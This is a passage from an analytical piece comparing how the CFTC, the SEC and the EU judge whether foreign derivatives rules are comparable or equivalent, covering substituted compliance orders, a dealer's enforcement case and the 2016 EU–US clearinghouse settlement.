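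The EU did best where its rules were closest to the American ones. In July 2013 the CFTC's staff had found the two sets of rules "essentially identical" in several areas, including confirming trades, reconciling records and cancelling offsetting trades. These are the areas where the EU later received full rather than partial findings. The CFTC noted that its staff had applied a different standard from "comparable and comprehensive", but acknowledged that their work had informed its own.

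### The dissent

The commissioners approved the determinations by three votes to one, with Scott O'Malia dissenting. He had already objected to the underlying guidance in July (O'Malia, 2013, *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner Scott D. O'Malia*). In December he repeated his view that the guidance had no sound legal basis, and added that the process for comparing rules was flawed.

In the dissent that the CFTC published with the EU determination, O'Malia accused the majority of "a narrow rule-by-rule approach that leaves unanswered major regulatory gaps". His main example was Japan. One American regulation, 23.504, sets out what a dealer's trading documents must contain. The CFTC accepted Japan's rules as a substitute for seven of its provisions but not for (b)(5) and (b)(6). O'Malia said this clearly broke the understanding, reached by the OTC Derivatives Regulators Group a few months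 earlier, that regulators would compare broad categories of rules.

He also complained about the CFTC's decision on clearing. Japan and the US both required firms to clear interest rate swaps in yen, and the CFTC considered Japan's legal framework comparable. But it declined to make even a partial determination, because the two countries' requirements covered different firms and products. This difference could matter, since a trade outside Japan's requirement might go uncleared. But the CFTC could have considered a limited finding for trades covered by both requirements.

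O'Malia objected partly to the haste of the decision. The full commission had received the foreign regulators' comments on the draft determinations only a few days before the vote. The CFTC had also not finished its agreements with foreign supervisors on sharing information and visiting firms, so it was unclear how they would resolve disputes over access to records. He wanted to extend the temporary exemption while the regulators settled these issues. An extension would have allowed a more careful comparison but left foreign dealers free of many American requirements for longer.

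Chairman Gary Gensler and Commissioners Bart Chilton and Mark Wetjen defended the determinations in a joint statement. They called the determinations "broad" and said they had carefully reviewed each foreign provision and compared its "intended outcome" with the CFTC's regulatory objectives. This does not rebut the charge that they had worked rule by rule, because they were still comparing the purpose of each provision.

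O'Malia was right about the unit of comparison, because the CFTC split a single regulation into nine provisions rather than comparing broad categories. He was less fair in suggesting that it had picked out foreign rules "identical to our rules". In its EU findings on clearing members, position limits and business continuity, the CFTC accepted rules that were plainly less specific than the American ones. The majority tested the outcomes that rules were intended to achieve, which are easier to find in a legal text than evidence that the rules work.

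A wider unit would probably have helped dealers with some of the partial findings, including those on Japan's trading documents, but it would not have removed the exceptions about access to information, which caused much of the remaining duplication for European dealers.

### Later determinations

The 2013 determinations did not cover capital, because the CFTC had not yet finished its own capital rules for swap dealers. The CFTC lists four determinations on margin between September 2016 and April 2019. Applications on capital and financial reporting arrived in 2021, for the UK in May and for the EU, Mexico and Japan in September.

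The CFTC issued its determination for British nonbank dealers in 2024, about three years after the application. In 2013 the European Commission and ESMA had waited a little over seven months, and an expiring exemption had put pressure on the CFTC to decide. Capital rules need more technical work than rules on compliance officers, so the longer wait doesn't show that the CFTC had become stricter. But it does suggest that dealers can spend years under two sets of rules before they learn whether complying with one is enough.

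## How did the SEC judge foreign rules for security-based swap dealers?

The SEC started later than the CFTC and promised to avoid the rule-by-rule method that Commissioner O'Malia had criticised. Its rule 3a71-6, adopted in 2016, sets the terms of substituted compliance for foreign security-based swap dealers. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection With Certain Requirements* (2021), which applies the rule to French dealers, describes a "holistic approach" that does not depend on "requirement-by-requirement similarity". Yet the order fills 55 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and much of it concerns individual articles of EU law.

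### What the SEC needed before it would defer

Under rule 3a71-6, the SEC considers the scope and objectives of the foreign requirements, and how effectively the foreign authority supervises firms and enforces the rules. The SEC said it would find it difficult to accept a regime that supervised a dealer's local activities but not its cross-border ones.

This factor shaped the SEC's order for France. The Autorité des Marchés Financiers (AMF), which regulates French securities markets, sorts investment firms into four tiers and gives the first tier the most attention. SEC staff learned that the AMF would treat every firm using substituted compliance as Tier 1, and the SEC then limited the order to firms supervised in that tier. If the AMF moved a dealer to a lower tier, the dealer would lose substituted compliance even if the French rules had not changed. The order therefore gives supervision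 more weight than it had in the CFTC's EU findings, although a firm's tier indicates only how much attention it is due, not how good the inspectors are.

The SEC must also have a memorandum of understanding with the foreign authority on supervisory and enforcement cooperation. Industry groups argued that assurances from the two French authorities, the AMF and the banking supervisor ACPR, would give the SEC access to any information held by the European Central Bank. The SEC disagreed and required a separate agreement with the central bank, because the bank has its own responsibilities for capital and margin. French dealers could not use the order until both agreements were in place, and they would lose it if either ended. The CFTC, by contrast, had approved its 2013 determinations before finishing its agreements with foreign supervisors.

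Finally, a foreign authority can apply only if it gives "adequate assurances" that no law or policy would prevent the firms it supervises from giving the SEC prompt access to their books or submitting to on-site inspections. A law that blocks either one can therefore rule out an application before anyone compares the rules.

### Five countries and a deadline

The rule had little effect at first, because dealers did not yet have to register with the SEC. In December 2019 the SEC completed its rules for cross-border business, and its staff issued guidance for authorities that wanted to apply. Dealers would start counting their trades towards the registration threshold on August 6, 2021, and start registering on November 1.

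The SEC issued its first final order, for Germany, on December 22, 2020. On the same day it proposed an order for France, only 13 days after the date of the French application. It reopened that proposal for comment in April 2021, mainly because of doubts about capital requirements, and issued the final order on July 23. The UK order followed on July 30, a week before firms had to start counting their security-based swaps toward the threshold for registering as dealers. Orders for Spain and Switzerland came later that year.

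### How a holistic test produced a long list

For each American requirement, the SEC listed the foreign provisions that a dealer had to be "subject to and comply with". For example, the American statute requires, in one sentence, that a dealer have robust and professional risk management systems adequate for its day-to-day business. For that requirement, the SEC's proposal for France listed nine consecutive articles of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, each on a different kind or source of risk, and provisions from several other EU laws.

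SIFMA (2021), an American trade association for securities firms, objected that the list was far more detailed than the American rule. The SEC replied that keeping only the EU provisions that most resembled its own would be inconsistent with a holistic approach. It also pointed out that nobody had to use substituted compliance. It then added provisions on governance, conflicts of interest and the pay of senior staff to the list, and removed one French article that imposed no duties on firms.

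When the SEC compares two regimes as wholes, every foreign provision that counts in the regime's favour can become an obligation. A French dealer that breaks an EU rule on senior pay may therefore break the American rule on risk management, which doesn't mention pay. The SEC's reasoning is consistent, since a group of rules may not achieve its result if firms can ignore some of them. But the SEC concluded that breaking any of the provisions would be inconsistent with the American requirement, and did not show that each one was necessary.

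In one case, the SEC shortened the list of foreign rules that dealers had to follow in place of an American one. The American rule requires a dealer to send its counterparty a record of each trade and have the counterparty verify it. The SEC first proposed that French dealers comply with both MiFID and the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), the EU's main law on OTC derivatives. After the industry complained of duplication, the SEC decided that EMIR was enough and dropped the MiFID provisions. It kept EMIR's requirement to have procedures for reporting unconfirmed trades to the authorities each month, although the American rule has no equivalent.

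The words "subject to" caused another difficulty, because many EMIR duties depend on the counterparty being established in the EU and so might not apply to a French dealer's trade with an American company. The SEC therefore required the dealer to treat the American company as if it were the kind of counterparty that EMIR covers. ESMA's guidance already supported this approach. The CFTC had refused to let a dealer volunteer to follow a foreign law that did not apply to it. The SEC required something similar, but of dealers that were already subject to EMIR, and it could enforce the duty itself as a condition of its order.

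For some requirements, EU law gives supervision to the country where a firm provides the service, so a French dealer with a branch elsewhere in the EU could be following the same MiFID rule in both places under two supervisors. The SEC would accept compliance with such a rule only where the AMF or the ACPR supervised it. SIFMA warned that this would produce "an untenable patchwork of substituted compliance". Dropping the MiFID provisions on confirmations and trading documents reduced the problem, but the SEC kept the restriction. The restriction makes sense if the SEC is comparing supervision as well as rules, since its memorandum with the French authorities could not make another country's supervisor cooperate.

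### What dealers could and could not choose

A dealer that used substituted compliance for an entity-level requirement had to use it for all the security-based swap business that French and EU rules covered. For any other business, it had to comply with the American requirement directly or use another country's order. A dealer could use substituted compliance for just part of the covered business only under the rules that protect counterparties, such as the duty to recommend suitable trades, and the record requirements linked to them.

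The SEC also divided requirements between the two groups differently from the CFTC. It treated confirming trades and reconciling records as entity-level requirements, as Société Générale had wanted the CFTC to do in 2013. This spared dealers from running two back-office systems, but industry groups pointed out that American requirements could now reach a French dealer's trades with non-American customers, who might have to sign new documents. The groups asked for an extra year to prepare, and the SEC refused.

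Rule 3a71-6 does not allow substituted compliance for some American requirements:

- the prohibitions on fraud
- registration as a dealer, and registration of securities offerings
- the rules for trades with customers who do not meet the legal test for trading swaps freely
- the segregation of customers' assets
- a counterparty's right to insist on clearing
- reporting trades to regulators and publishing trade data

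When the SEC needed information, it preferred to ask dealers for copies of what they already produced. The American rule requires dealers to promptly report any dispute over a swap's value that exceeds $20 million and has lasted three or five business days, depending on the counterparty. The EU rule requires them to report, at least monthly, disputes above €15 million that have lasted at least 15 business days. The SEC accepted the EU rule on condition that dealers also sent it the reports they made under that rule.

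The condition saves dealers from writing a second report, but the SEC may receive the information much later. A dispute could be about seven weeks old by the time it appears in a monthly report. The SEC acknowledged the delay but decided that "on balance" the outcomes were still comparable. It did not explain why, although it had said that valuation errors can leave a firm exposed to losses without enough collateral.

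### Why the SEC added a capital test

The SEC was much less flexible about capital. Its rule for dealers without an American banking supervisor, rule 18a-1, is designed to ensure that a dealer can pay its debts quickly and, if it fails, wind down without a formal insolvency. The dealer calculates its net worth and subtracts assets it could not easily sell, such as buildings and most unsecured loans. It must have at least $100 million left if it uses its own models, and at least $20 million after a further deduction for possible falls in the value of its positions. The $20 million minimum can be higher for larger businesses. The dealer therefore always has more than a dollar of highly liquid assets for every dollar it owes to ordinary creditors.

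French dealers follow the Basel standard, an international set of capital rules designed for banks. Since banks exist to make loans, the standard lets a firm count loans and property towards its capital. It also differs from the SEC's rule in how it treats initial margin, which is collateral that a dealer hands over at the start of a trade and can't use until the other side returns it. The SEC's rule counts initial margin towards capital only if an affiliate has lent the dealer the money for it and bears the risk of not getting it back.

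A hypothetical dealer has $1,300 million of assets and $1,000 million of debts. Its assets are $950 million in cash and securities, $200 million in margin held by counterparties, and $150 million in property and unsecured loans. Under the Basel standard, the $300 million difference between its assets and debts can count as capital. The SEC's test requires liquid assets to exceed debts by at least $100 million. Only the cash and securities count as liquid, so the dealer's liquid assets are $50 million less than its debts. If the dealer had financed the margin with a loan from an affiliate instead of some of its other borrowing, the margin would count too, and the dealer would pass with $1,150 million of liquid assets.

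In April 2021 the SEC asked for comments on a condition to close this gap. A dealer would need enough liquid assets to cover its debts due in the next 365 days, and would have to record that calculation every quarter. It would also need at least $100 million of equity made up of highly liquid assets. In a second letter, SIFMA called the condition unnecessary because the dealers mostly traded securities and derivatives and did little unsecured lending. EU law already required them to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, finance long-term obligations with stable funding, and test their own liquidity. SIFMA also complained that firms would have to reclassify every asset on their balance sheets, and warned that some might leave the American market.

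The SEC revised the condition into what it called a "simplified net liquid assets test", which was easier to apply but stricter in one respect. It defined liquid assets using categories that dealers already used in their accounts, drawing on a table of six British dealers' balance sheets that SIFMA had supplied. But liquid assets now had to exceed all of a dealer's debts, not only those due within a year, by at least $100 million before the deduction and $20 million after it.

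The SEC acknowledged that EU rules would make dealers hold "significant levels of liquid assets". It still found the outcomes different because a dealer could comply with those rules without having a dollar of liquid assets for every dollar of debt. This is true, but the SEC was defining the outcome by the formula in the American rule, so only a rule with a similar formula could achieve it. If the SEC had asked whether a dealer could meet its obligations during a crisis, the EU's liquidity rules would have had a better chance. But 30 days of liquidity may not be enough to wind down a dealer with many long-term swaps, so the SEC had a reason to want more than the EU's rules guaranteed.

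### Does needing a condition mean the rules aren't comparable?

Better Markets (2021), the advocacy group that had pressed the CFTC to examine enforcement records, wrote to the SEC about the French and British applications. In its letter on the French application, it argued that the need for conditions showed the foreign rules had failed the test, and it described the conditions as "ad hoc, custom-made rules" that made up for inadequate foreign ones. On capital, it said that using conditions to imitate the American requirements would undermine the whole point of substituted compliance, and it urged the SEC to consider refusing.

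The SEC answered that rule 3a71-6 expressly allows conditional findings. It added that many of the conditions only ensured that the French and EU rules applied to the business in question. It conceded that others, such as requiring copies of dispute reports, helped make the outcomes comparable.

This answers the legal objection but only part of the objection in principle. When the SEC only requires a dealer to send it an existing report, the dealer is still mainly following the foreign rule. But the capital condition adds a simplified version of the American test to the EU's rules, which makes it less accurate to call those rules "comparable". Better Markets was right that the EU's capital rules did not pass the SEC's test on their own, but that doesn't mean the SEC should have refused substituted compliance. If the condition makes up for what the EU's rules lack, Americans who trade with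 the dealer have much the same protection, and the dealer avoids some of the duplication.

Better Markets also wanted a "well-supported, evidence-based determination" that foreign rules would produce substantially similar outcomes. The SEC said it had met this demand by closely reading foreign requirements and carefully considering outcomes. This was a modest standard of evidence. The SEC considered supervision, but its published reasons for accepting the French risk rules mostly describe what the provisions require and include no figures on how often French dealers had confirmed trades late or misjudged their risks.

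### Who decides whether a dealer has broken a foreign rule?

A dealer that breaks a listed foreign provision can also be in breach of American law, so the industry wanted to know who would interpret those provisions. SIFMA asked the SEC to promise that it would find no violation if the foreign authority had found no breach of its own rule and the dealer's conduct would have satisfied the American requirement. It also asked the SEC not to examine independently whether firms were complying with French or EU law.

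The SEC refused both requests. It expected to consider foreign authorities' views, but said that it alone had to decide whether a dealer had met the conditions of its order and complied with American securities law.

The SEC's refusal to give up examinations is easy to defend, because agreeing would have let a foreign supervisor protect every dealer in its country by never looking for breaches. The first request was more reasonable, because it covered only dealers whose conduct would have complied with the American rule anyway. Those dealers would have achieved the result the SEC wanted, and the foreign authority would have had no complaint. By rejecting that request, the SEC kept the power to punish a dealer for breaking a foreign rule stricter than its own.

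### The dealer that had enough liquid assets

The first condition to cause serious trouble for MUFG Securities EMEA, a dealer in the UK, was a capital condition that the SEC had written itself. It appears in the British order and is the same kind as the one in the French order. From January 1, 2022, a dealer had to hold the required net liquid assets and make a record every quarter showing that it did. MUFG Securities EMEA registered in November 2021 and chose substituted compliance for capital and many other requirements.

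In November 2023, SEC staff asked for two of the quarterly records. Six weeks later the firm replied that it had never made any and had not known it had to. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), the firm then produced a calculation for June 30, 2023 that overstated its net liquid assets by about 80%, though it still had enough after correcting the mistake. In August 2024, after the SEC had opened an investigation, the firm calculated the figures for all eleven quarter-ends from December 2021 to June 2024 and reported enough liquid assets at each one.

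The SEC decided that late records could not satisfy the condition retroactively. The firm had therefore never qualified for substituted compliance for capital, and it lost several other permissions that depended on that status. It should have recorded its capital under the American formula every month, filed full monthly reports in the American format, and published financial statements under American accounting standards. It had done none of this because it thought British rules applied instead.

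These links between permissions arose partly because SIFMA, an industry group, asked the SEC to let dealers follow American record-keeping rules for some records and foreign rules for others. The SEC agreed but tied certain records and reports to the capital rules they supported, so that dealers could not create a gap by combining the two systems.

The firm had other failures besides the missing quarterly records. It never sent the SEC its audited British accounts for 2021, and it sent some compliance reports up to 21 months after its management received them. The SEC also found that the firm had falsely claimed in its registration documents to have procedures for meeting all the conditions. The firm had relied on staff saying that the procedures existed, without checking. It settled the case in August 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to pay $9.8 million. The penalty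 covers all these failures, so it does not show how much the SEC would fine a firm for missing quarterly records alone.

The SEC listed violations concerning records, reports, compliance, supervision, risk management and the registration documents, but not a breach of the American capital rule itself. According to the firm's own figures, the outcome that the capital condition was meant to secure had held on every date tested.

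The records still mattered, because until August 2024 neither the firm nor the SEC knew whether the firm had held enough liquid assets at ten of the eleven quarter-ends. The firm's first attempt to work this out was badly wrong. If it had fallen short in 2022, nobody would have noticed in time to act, so a regulator that wants dealers to be able to pay their debts has good reason to want timely proof that they can.

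The further breaches are harder to justify by outcomes. Nobody had expected a British dealer using substituted compliance to publish accounts under American standards, and the missing quarterly records did not make its British accounts less informative. The SEC had judged British rules by their outcomes when it wrote the order, but it held the dealer to a list of conditions, and missing one could undo several permissions. The order could have let a dealer that held the required assets throughout repair a missed record within a fixed period, while still ending substituted compliance for a dealer that had run short.

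MUFG Securities EMEA continued to rely on foreign rules after the settlement. Its *Amended Notice of Reliance on Substituted Compliance* (2025), filed three weeks later, claims substituted compliance for every requirement it lists, including capital.

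## How does the European Union decide that foreign financial rules are equivalent?

The European Commission's usual test for equivalence is much shorter than an SEC order. The foreign rules must be legally binding, the foreign authorities must supervise and enforce them effectively, and the regime must achieve the same results as the corresponding EU law. Even a good voluntary industry code fails this test because it is not legally binding. *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017), a Commission staff paper, explains that the Commission compares regulatory results rather than looking for "word-for-word sameness of legal texts".

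### Each law sets its own criteria

The European Commission gets its power to decide that foreign financial rules are equivalent from separate EU financial laws, not from a single law on equivalence. In 2017 there were about 15 of these laws. Each had its own criteria, and some required only part of the usual test.

The criteria can vary even within one law, such as EMIR, the derivatives law. Before the Commission accepts a country's rules for clearinghouses, it must find them binding, equivalent to EMIR and effectively enforced. According to a memorandum between the SEC and ESMA, it must also find that the country has an effective equivalent system for recognising foreign clearinghouses. For trades that do not go through a clearinghouse, the European Commission (2021) explained in a decision on Australia that it had to check whether they would expose EU markets to more risk.

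The Australian criterion concerns an outcome, although one that is hard to measure. The criterion about recognising foreign clearinghouses is about reciprocity, since a government doesn't make its own clearinghouses safer by admitting European ones. Other laws include criteria on tax standards, professional secrecy or controls on money laundering. The law on managers of alternative investment funds, such as hedge funds, requires the Commission to consider whether EU firms have difficulty setting up in the other country.

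European Commission staff admitted in 2017 that EU laws were not always coherent about how far to assess a foreign country's supervision as well as its rules. In *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019), a formal policy statement, the Commission gave up on a single procedure for every area, concluding that it would be "extremely difficult" to implement. This is reasonable, because a decision that slightly lowers a bank's capital requirement needs less scrutiny than one that lets foreign firms serve EU customers. But a government that has been through one assessment can't assume that the next will work the same way.

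### From a request to a decision

A foreign government can ask the Commission for an assessment but has no right to one. The Commission first weighs the likely benefits for firms and investors in the EU. It then identifies the risks that more business with the country would bring, and focuses on those when it examines the country's rules.

The foreign authorities supply much of the information. The Commission sends them questionnaires, explains the procedure, gives indicative timelines and discusses their answers with them. It can also ask ESMA or the EU's banking and insurance authorities for technical advice.

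The Commission usually drafts its decision as an implementing act, which it can adopt only after a committee of member-state representatives votes in favour. The European Parliament can send observers to the committee but has no formal role. By 2019 the Commission was generally publishing its drafts for 30 days of public comment. The final decision can cover all or part of a regime, carry conditions, or expire on a set date.

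Once the Commission has accepted a country's rules for clearinghouses, ESMA must still decide whether to recognise each clearinghouse that wants to serve EU firms.

### How ESMA assessed American and Japanese rules

ESMA published its first large set of assessments under EMIR in September 2013. ESMA (2013) says it based its advice on a factual assessment of each country's rules but also considered possible consequences for the stability and protection of EU entities. For clearinghouses, Hedgeweek's *ESMA advises Commission on equivalence of non-European derivatives rules* reports that ESMA found the regimes of Australia and Switzerland equivalent and proposed conditional equivalence for Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and the United States.

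*ESMA advises European Commission that U.S. Derivatives Regulatory Regime is Broadly Equivalent* (Hamilton, 2013) reports that ESMA considered "from a holistic perspective" whether the American regime could meet EMIR's objectives. ESMA also identified specific areas in which the American rules alone were not enough.

ESMA's advice on trade repositories, the databases that American law calls swap data repositories, shows how it combined the two. ESMA singled out two areas, the separation of a repository's operations and the collection of data on valuation and collateral. Regulators use these data to see who could lose money. If a bank's counterparty owes it €50 million on a swap and has handed over €45 million in collateral, the bank has €5 million at risk. Regulators can't calculate that amount from a database that records the trade but not its value or the collateral.

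Despite the gaps in these two areas, ESMA advised that American repositories would qualify if their internal policies covered both in a way that was legally binding and broadly equivalent to EMIR. Comparing specific areas showed ESMA what was missing, and judging by objectives allowed it to accept a substitute that did not copy the EU text.

ESMA treated American clearinghouses in the same way. It would recognise only those whose binding internal policies made up for the gaps it had identified, and a clearinghouse that later weakened those policies would lose its recognition. ESMA therefore counted rules that a clearinghouse had written for itself, as long as they were legally binding, whereas the CFTC refused to let a dealer volunteer to follow a foreign law. Two clearinghouses under the same American law could get different answers, so the decision about a country was partly a decision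 about individual firms.

ESMA also found Japan's rules for clearinghouses largely equivalent, but IBA Japan, a bankers' association, reported conditions on the default fund and the default waterfall. A default fund is money that members pay in to cover losses if one of them fails. The waterfall is the order in which the clearinghouse uses the failed member's collateral, the clearinghouse's own money and the other members' contributions. The details of a waterfall rule are hard to separate from its outcome, because changing the order changes who bears the losses.

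ESMA also looked at American supervision, which it described as robust, with decades of experience. But it was concerned that neither the SEC nor the CFTC had enough secure funding for long-term projects such as new market surveillance systems. Funding doesn't prove that supervision works, but this concern was more specific than anything the CFTC wrote about European supervisors three months later.

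ESMA judged reciprocity generously. It advised that American law provided an effective equivalent system for recognising foreign clearinghouses, but noted that American authorities did not use that system on a long-term basis. In practice, they required foreign clearinghouses to submit to their direct jurisdiction and follow two sets of rules. A strict assessment of outcomes would have given more weight to this practice than to the better treatment the law allowed.

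These conditions disappointed some in the industry. JWG's *EU US OTC equivalency or just another regulatory tug of war* compared ESMA's recommendations to "an invitation to join the queue at border control".

### Closer scrutiny for larger markets

Under a principle it calls proportionality, the Commission most closely examines "high-impact" countries. These are countries where EU firms are likely to make heavy use of an equivalence decision and a mistaken assessment could threaten the EU's financial stability. In 2019 the Commission wrote that foreign regimes need not be identical to the EU's but must ensure the same outcomes "in full", and that it might expect "stronger assurances" of this from high-impact countries.

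Deslandes, Dias and Magnus (2019), in *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation*, an analysis for the European Parliament, noted that the Communication outlined a stronger regime for high-impact countries, though it did not specifically deal with Brexit. The United Kingdom, then preparing to leave the EU, was the obvious candidate for that regime. The EU had just agreed on a similar law for investment firms. Under that law, if a country's firms were likely to be systemically important to the EU, the Commission could find that country's rules equivalent only after a "detailed and granular assessment".

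A hypothetical calculation shows why examining two countries equally closely can be wasteful. Suppose an extra round of checks costs €10 million and lowers the chance of missing a serious gap in a country's rules from 2% to 1%. For a country where a missed gap would cost EU firms €1 billion, the checks would save €10 million on average and only break even. For one where it would cost them €100 billion, the checks would save €1 billion on average.

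Proportionality is harder to defend when it changes the result a country must achieve than when it changes the evidence the country must provide. The Commission's phrase about stronger assurances refers to evidence. But in its decisions on clearinghouses, the Commission also used thresholds to justify lighter treatment of some "lower impact" countries, although EMIR's criteria made no distinction by size. Rules that would fail in a large country could then pass in a small one. That may be a sensible way to manage risk, but it makes "equivalent" mean different things in different decisions.

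It also makes equivalence hardest to obtain for the countries whose firms would gain the most from it. A country's impact depends partly on how much business its firms do with the EU, and firms that do more business there gain more from following one set of rules.

### Requirement by requirement after all

In 2019, the EU agreed amendments to EMIR under which equivalence is no longer enough for the most important foreign clearinghouses. A clearinghouse that is systemically important to the EU, known as "Tier 2", must also meet requirements based on EMIR itself. It can ask ESMA to accept compliance with its home rules instead, which is called comparable compliance. ESMA's *Technical Advice on Comparable Compliance under article 25a of EMIR* (2019) covers how to judge these requests. As a last resort, the clearinghouse may have to serve EU firms from a company authorised in the EU.

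ESMA proposed comparing the rules requirement by requirement and applying a different benchmark to "core provisions" of EMIR. This looked much like the "chapter by chapter" method for which it had criticised the CFTC in 2013.

The derivatives industry then made a similar complaint about ESMA. ISDA (2019), writing with other associations, argued that a foreign regime might achieve the aim of one EMIR requirement through a rule that corresponds to a different requirement. For example, a clearinghouse that collects unusually high margin may need less money in its default fund. In a strict line-by-line comparison, the smaller fund would count as a failure and the extra margin might not count at all.

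The European Commission (2020) recorded further objections when it prepared the detailed rules. One was that clearinghouses could end up under overlapping regulators, and another was that they would have no alternative route if their home law made it impossible to comply with EMIR. Some respondents also thought the method contradicted the G20's 2013 promise on deference. They accepted, however, that a detailed comparison could help ESMA organise its work.

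ESMA needed the detail because a Tier 2 clearinghouse remains subject to EU requirements, and ESMA has to know which of them each foreign rule replaces. Under an ordinary equivalence decision, EU authorities largely rely on the foreign regime instead. The CFTC and the SEC were in the same position as ESMA when they assessed rules for foreign dealers, and they also ended up with long lists of provisions. Regulators that keep jurisdiction over a firm seem to need a fairly narrow unit of comparison, even when they say they judge outcomes. ESMA can still count a strong margin rule in favour of a weak default fund, but it has to make a deliberate decision to do so.

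### Is equivalence a legal finding or a political act?

The Commission accepts that it can declare a country's regime equivalent only if the regime meets every criterion in the relevant law. But it maintains that the law also leaves it free to refuse, and that a country has no right to a positive decision even if it can show that it qualifies. It describes each decision as a "unilateral and discretionary act of the EU", which it may change or withdraw at any time.

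In using this discretion, the Commission considers factors closely tied to the purpose of financial regulation, such as the size of the foreign market and the risk that firms will use it to avoid EU rules. It also considers factors less closely tied to that purpose, such as whether a decision fits EU policy on sanctions, money laundering and tax. Another such factor is how the other country treats EU firms, which the Commission announced in 2019 it would continue to consider.

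The Commission defends the wider considerations as indicators of the risk a country poses to financial stability or to people in the EU. This is convincing for money laundering, since criminal money can reach EU banks through a country with weak controls. It is much less convincing for tax policy, and it hardly explains why how a country treats EU firms should affect a judgement about its rules.

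Foreign governments and financial firms have complained about the uncertainty. In 2016 some of them asked for more transparency, predictability and consistency. The Commission responded by publishing more information about its work and giving foreign authorities a standard explanation of the process.

The Commission's best argument for discretion is that the EU would bear much of the damage if it relied on a foreign regime that failed, so the Commission needs to be able to refuse or withdraw equivalence when it sees a danger that the criteria don't cover. This justifies discretion about risk, but it doesn't justify refusing equivalence for unrelated reasons and presenting the decision as an assessment of equivalence.

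Because the Commission can refuse a country that qualifies, the lack of a decision is poor evidence that the country's rules are inadequate. ESMA gave conditional approval to American trade repositories in 2013, but by February 2017 the Commission had not found any country's rules for repositories equivalent. The Commission received ESMA's advice on Australia's rules for uncleared trades on October 1, 2013, and adopted its decision almost eight years later, on July 5, 2021. Some of the delay may have been technical, because rules for these trades were still changing, but an outsider can't easily tell how much was technical and how much political.

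The Commission can also put a time limit on an equivalence decision and let it expire without finding that anything has gone wrong. For example, its December 2018 decision on Swiss trading venues for shares expired on June 30, 2019.

### The decisions so far

By February 2017 the Commission had adopted 212 equivalence decisions, and 32 jurisdictions had at least one. Japan had the most with 17, followed by the United States and Canada with 16 each. By July 2019 the total exceeded 280, under about 40 legal provisions. That month the Commission repealed five decisions on credit rating agencies. Its website, last updated in December 2025, lists decisions by law but gives no total.

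These totals are a poor measure of market access, because they count a minor exemption the same as permission to serve customers across the EU. The Commission's 2017 figures show where the decisions were concentrated.

| Subject | What a positive decision allows | Jurisdictions accepted by February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | EU banks usually get better capital treatment for certain claims on institutions in the country | 23 |
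| Clearinghouses | The country's clearinghouses can seek ESMA's recognition to serve EU firms | 15 |
| Accounting standards | Foreign companies can present their accounts under home standards | 5 |
| Prospectuses | Foreign companies can offer securities in the EU with a prospectus written under home rules | None |
| Trade repositories | Foreign repositories can seek ESMA's recognition to collect EU firms' trade reports | None |
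| Investment firms | Foreign firms can serve professional clients across the EU | None |

The Commission had made no decisions on investment firms because it had not yet used any of its powers under the revised MiFID rules. More surprisingly, it had not declared any country's prospectus rules equivalent, although ESMA had accepted Israeli prospectuses with additional information attached. It had, however, accepted the accounting standards of Canada, China, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

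In December 2025 the European Commission described the test much as its staff had in 2017, with the same three parts. Several of its recent decisions are temporary or provisional. In September 2025 it renewed its finding that the rules in Brazil, Japan and Mexico on insurers' financial strength were "provisionally equivalent". In January 2025 it accepted British rules for clearinghouses only for a limited period, even though those rules began as EU law.

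## Why did the EU and the US need three years to accept each other's clearinghouse rules?

In September 2013, ESMA advised the European Commission that American clearinghouses with suitable internal rules could qualify for acceptance, but the Commission did not adopt its decision until March 15, 2016. The main technical dispute was about how much collateral a clearinghouse should collect on futures. The American rule was stricter than the EU's in one respect and looser in another, so each regime would have failed a line-by-line comparison with the other.

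### What European banks stood to lose

A clearinghouse has to pay one side of a trade even if the other side goes bankrupt. It deals directly only with its clearing members, which are banks and brokers that clear their own trades and their clients' trades. If a member defaults, the clearinghouse must sell the member's positions or transfer them to another member, and prices may move against it before it finishes. It collects initial margin in advance to cover losses from such price moves.

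European banks that used American clearinghouses had to hold capital against the risk that a clearinghouse would not pay them. EU law required less capital if the clearinghouse was "qualifying". American clearinghouses had this status only under temporary relief. To keep it, they needed recognition from ESMA, which could recognise them only if the Commission made a positive decision. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2016) thought that without that decision, EU firms would probably have stopped clearing in the US to avoid "significant capital penalties".

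The two sides also faced a deadline of June 21, 2016, when EU law would start requiring firms to clear certain interest rate derivatives. After that date, firms could no longer use an unrecognised American clearinghouse. When the two sides settled, FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, expressed relief that they had reached a deal before the clearing requirement began.

### From the first warning to the settlement

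The EU's detailed margin rules took effect in March 2013. That month, EACH, the association of European clearinghouses, warned in *EMIR Margin Standards* (2013) that the rules would disrupt consistent margin standards around the world. It named cross-border equivalence as the main issue.

The European Commission received ESMA's advice on September 1, 2013. In October 2014 it accepted the clearinghouse rules of Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore, but its talks with the Americans continued. On February 10, 2016, Jonathan Hill, the EU commissioner for financial services, and Timothy Massad, the chairman of the CFTC, announced an agreement. Their joint statement, *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (CFTC, 2016), set out what each side would do. Hill said the agreement followed "more than three years of discussion", which would mean the discussions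 began before ESMA gave its advice.

The European Commission adopted its decision on March 15, and it took effect on April 5. The CFTC (2016) unanimously approved a matching determination on March 16. The settlement left out clearinghouses supervised by the SEC, but the European Commission (2021) covered them in a later decision.

### Two days net or one day gross

To set initial margin, a clearinghouse has to assume how long it will need to close out a defaulting member's positions. The EU required it to assume at least two business days for futures and other exchange-traded contracts, while the US required at least one. Both required five days for most swaps, so the dispute was mainly about futures.

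The two sides also differed on how much client margin a clearing member had to pass on to the clearinghouse. The American rule required enough to cover each client separately, which is called gross margining. EU law allowed the member to offset clients' positions against each other and pass on only enough to cover the difference, which is called net margining.

A simplified example shows how these choices interact. Suppose the daily change in the value of one futures contract is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. Margin of 2.33*s* per contract then covers the loss on 99% of days. If each day's change is also independent of the last, the standard deviation over two days is √2 times as large, so the two-day margin is 3.29*s*. Now suppose clients A and B use the same clearing member.

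| Positions | American minimum: one day, gross | EU minimum: two days, net |
|---|---|---|
| A is long 100 contracts and B is short 60 | 160 × 2.33*s* = 373*s* | 40 × 3.29*s* = 132*s* |
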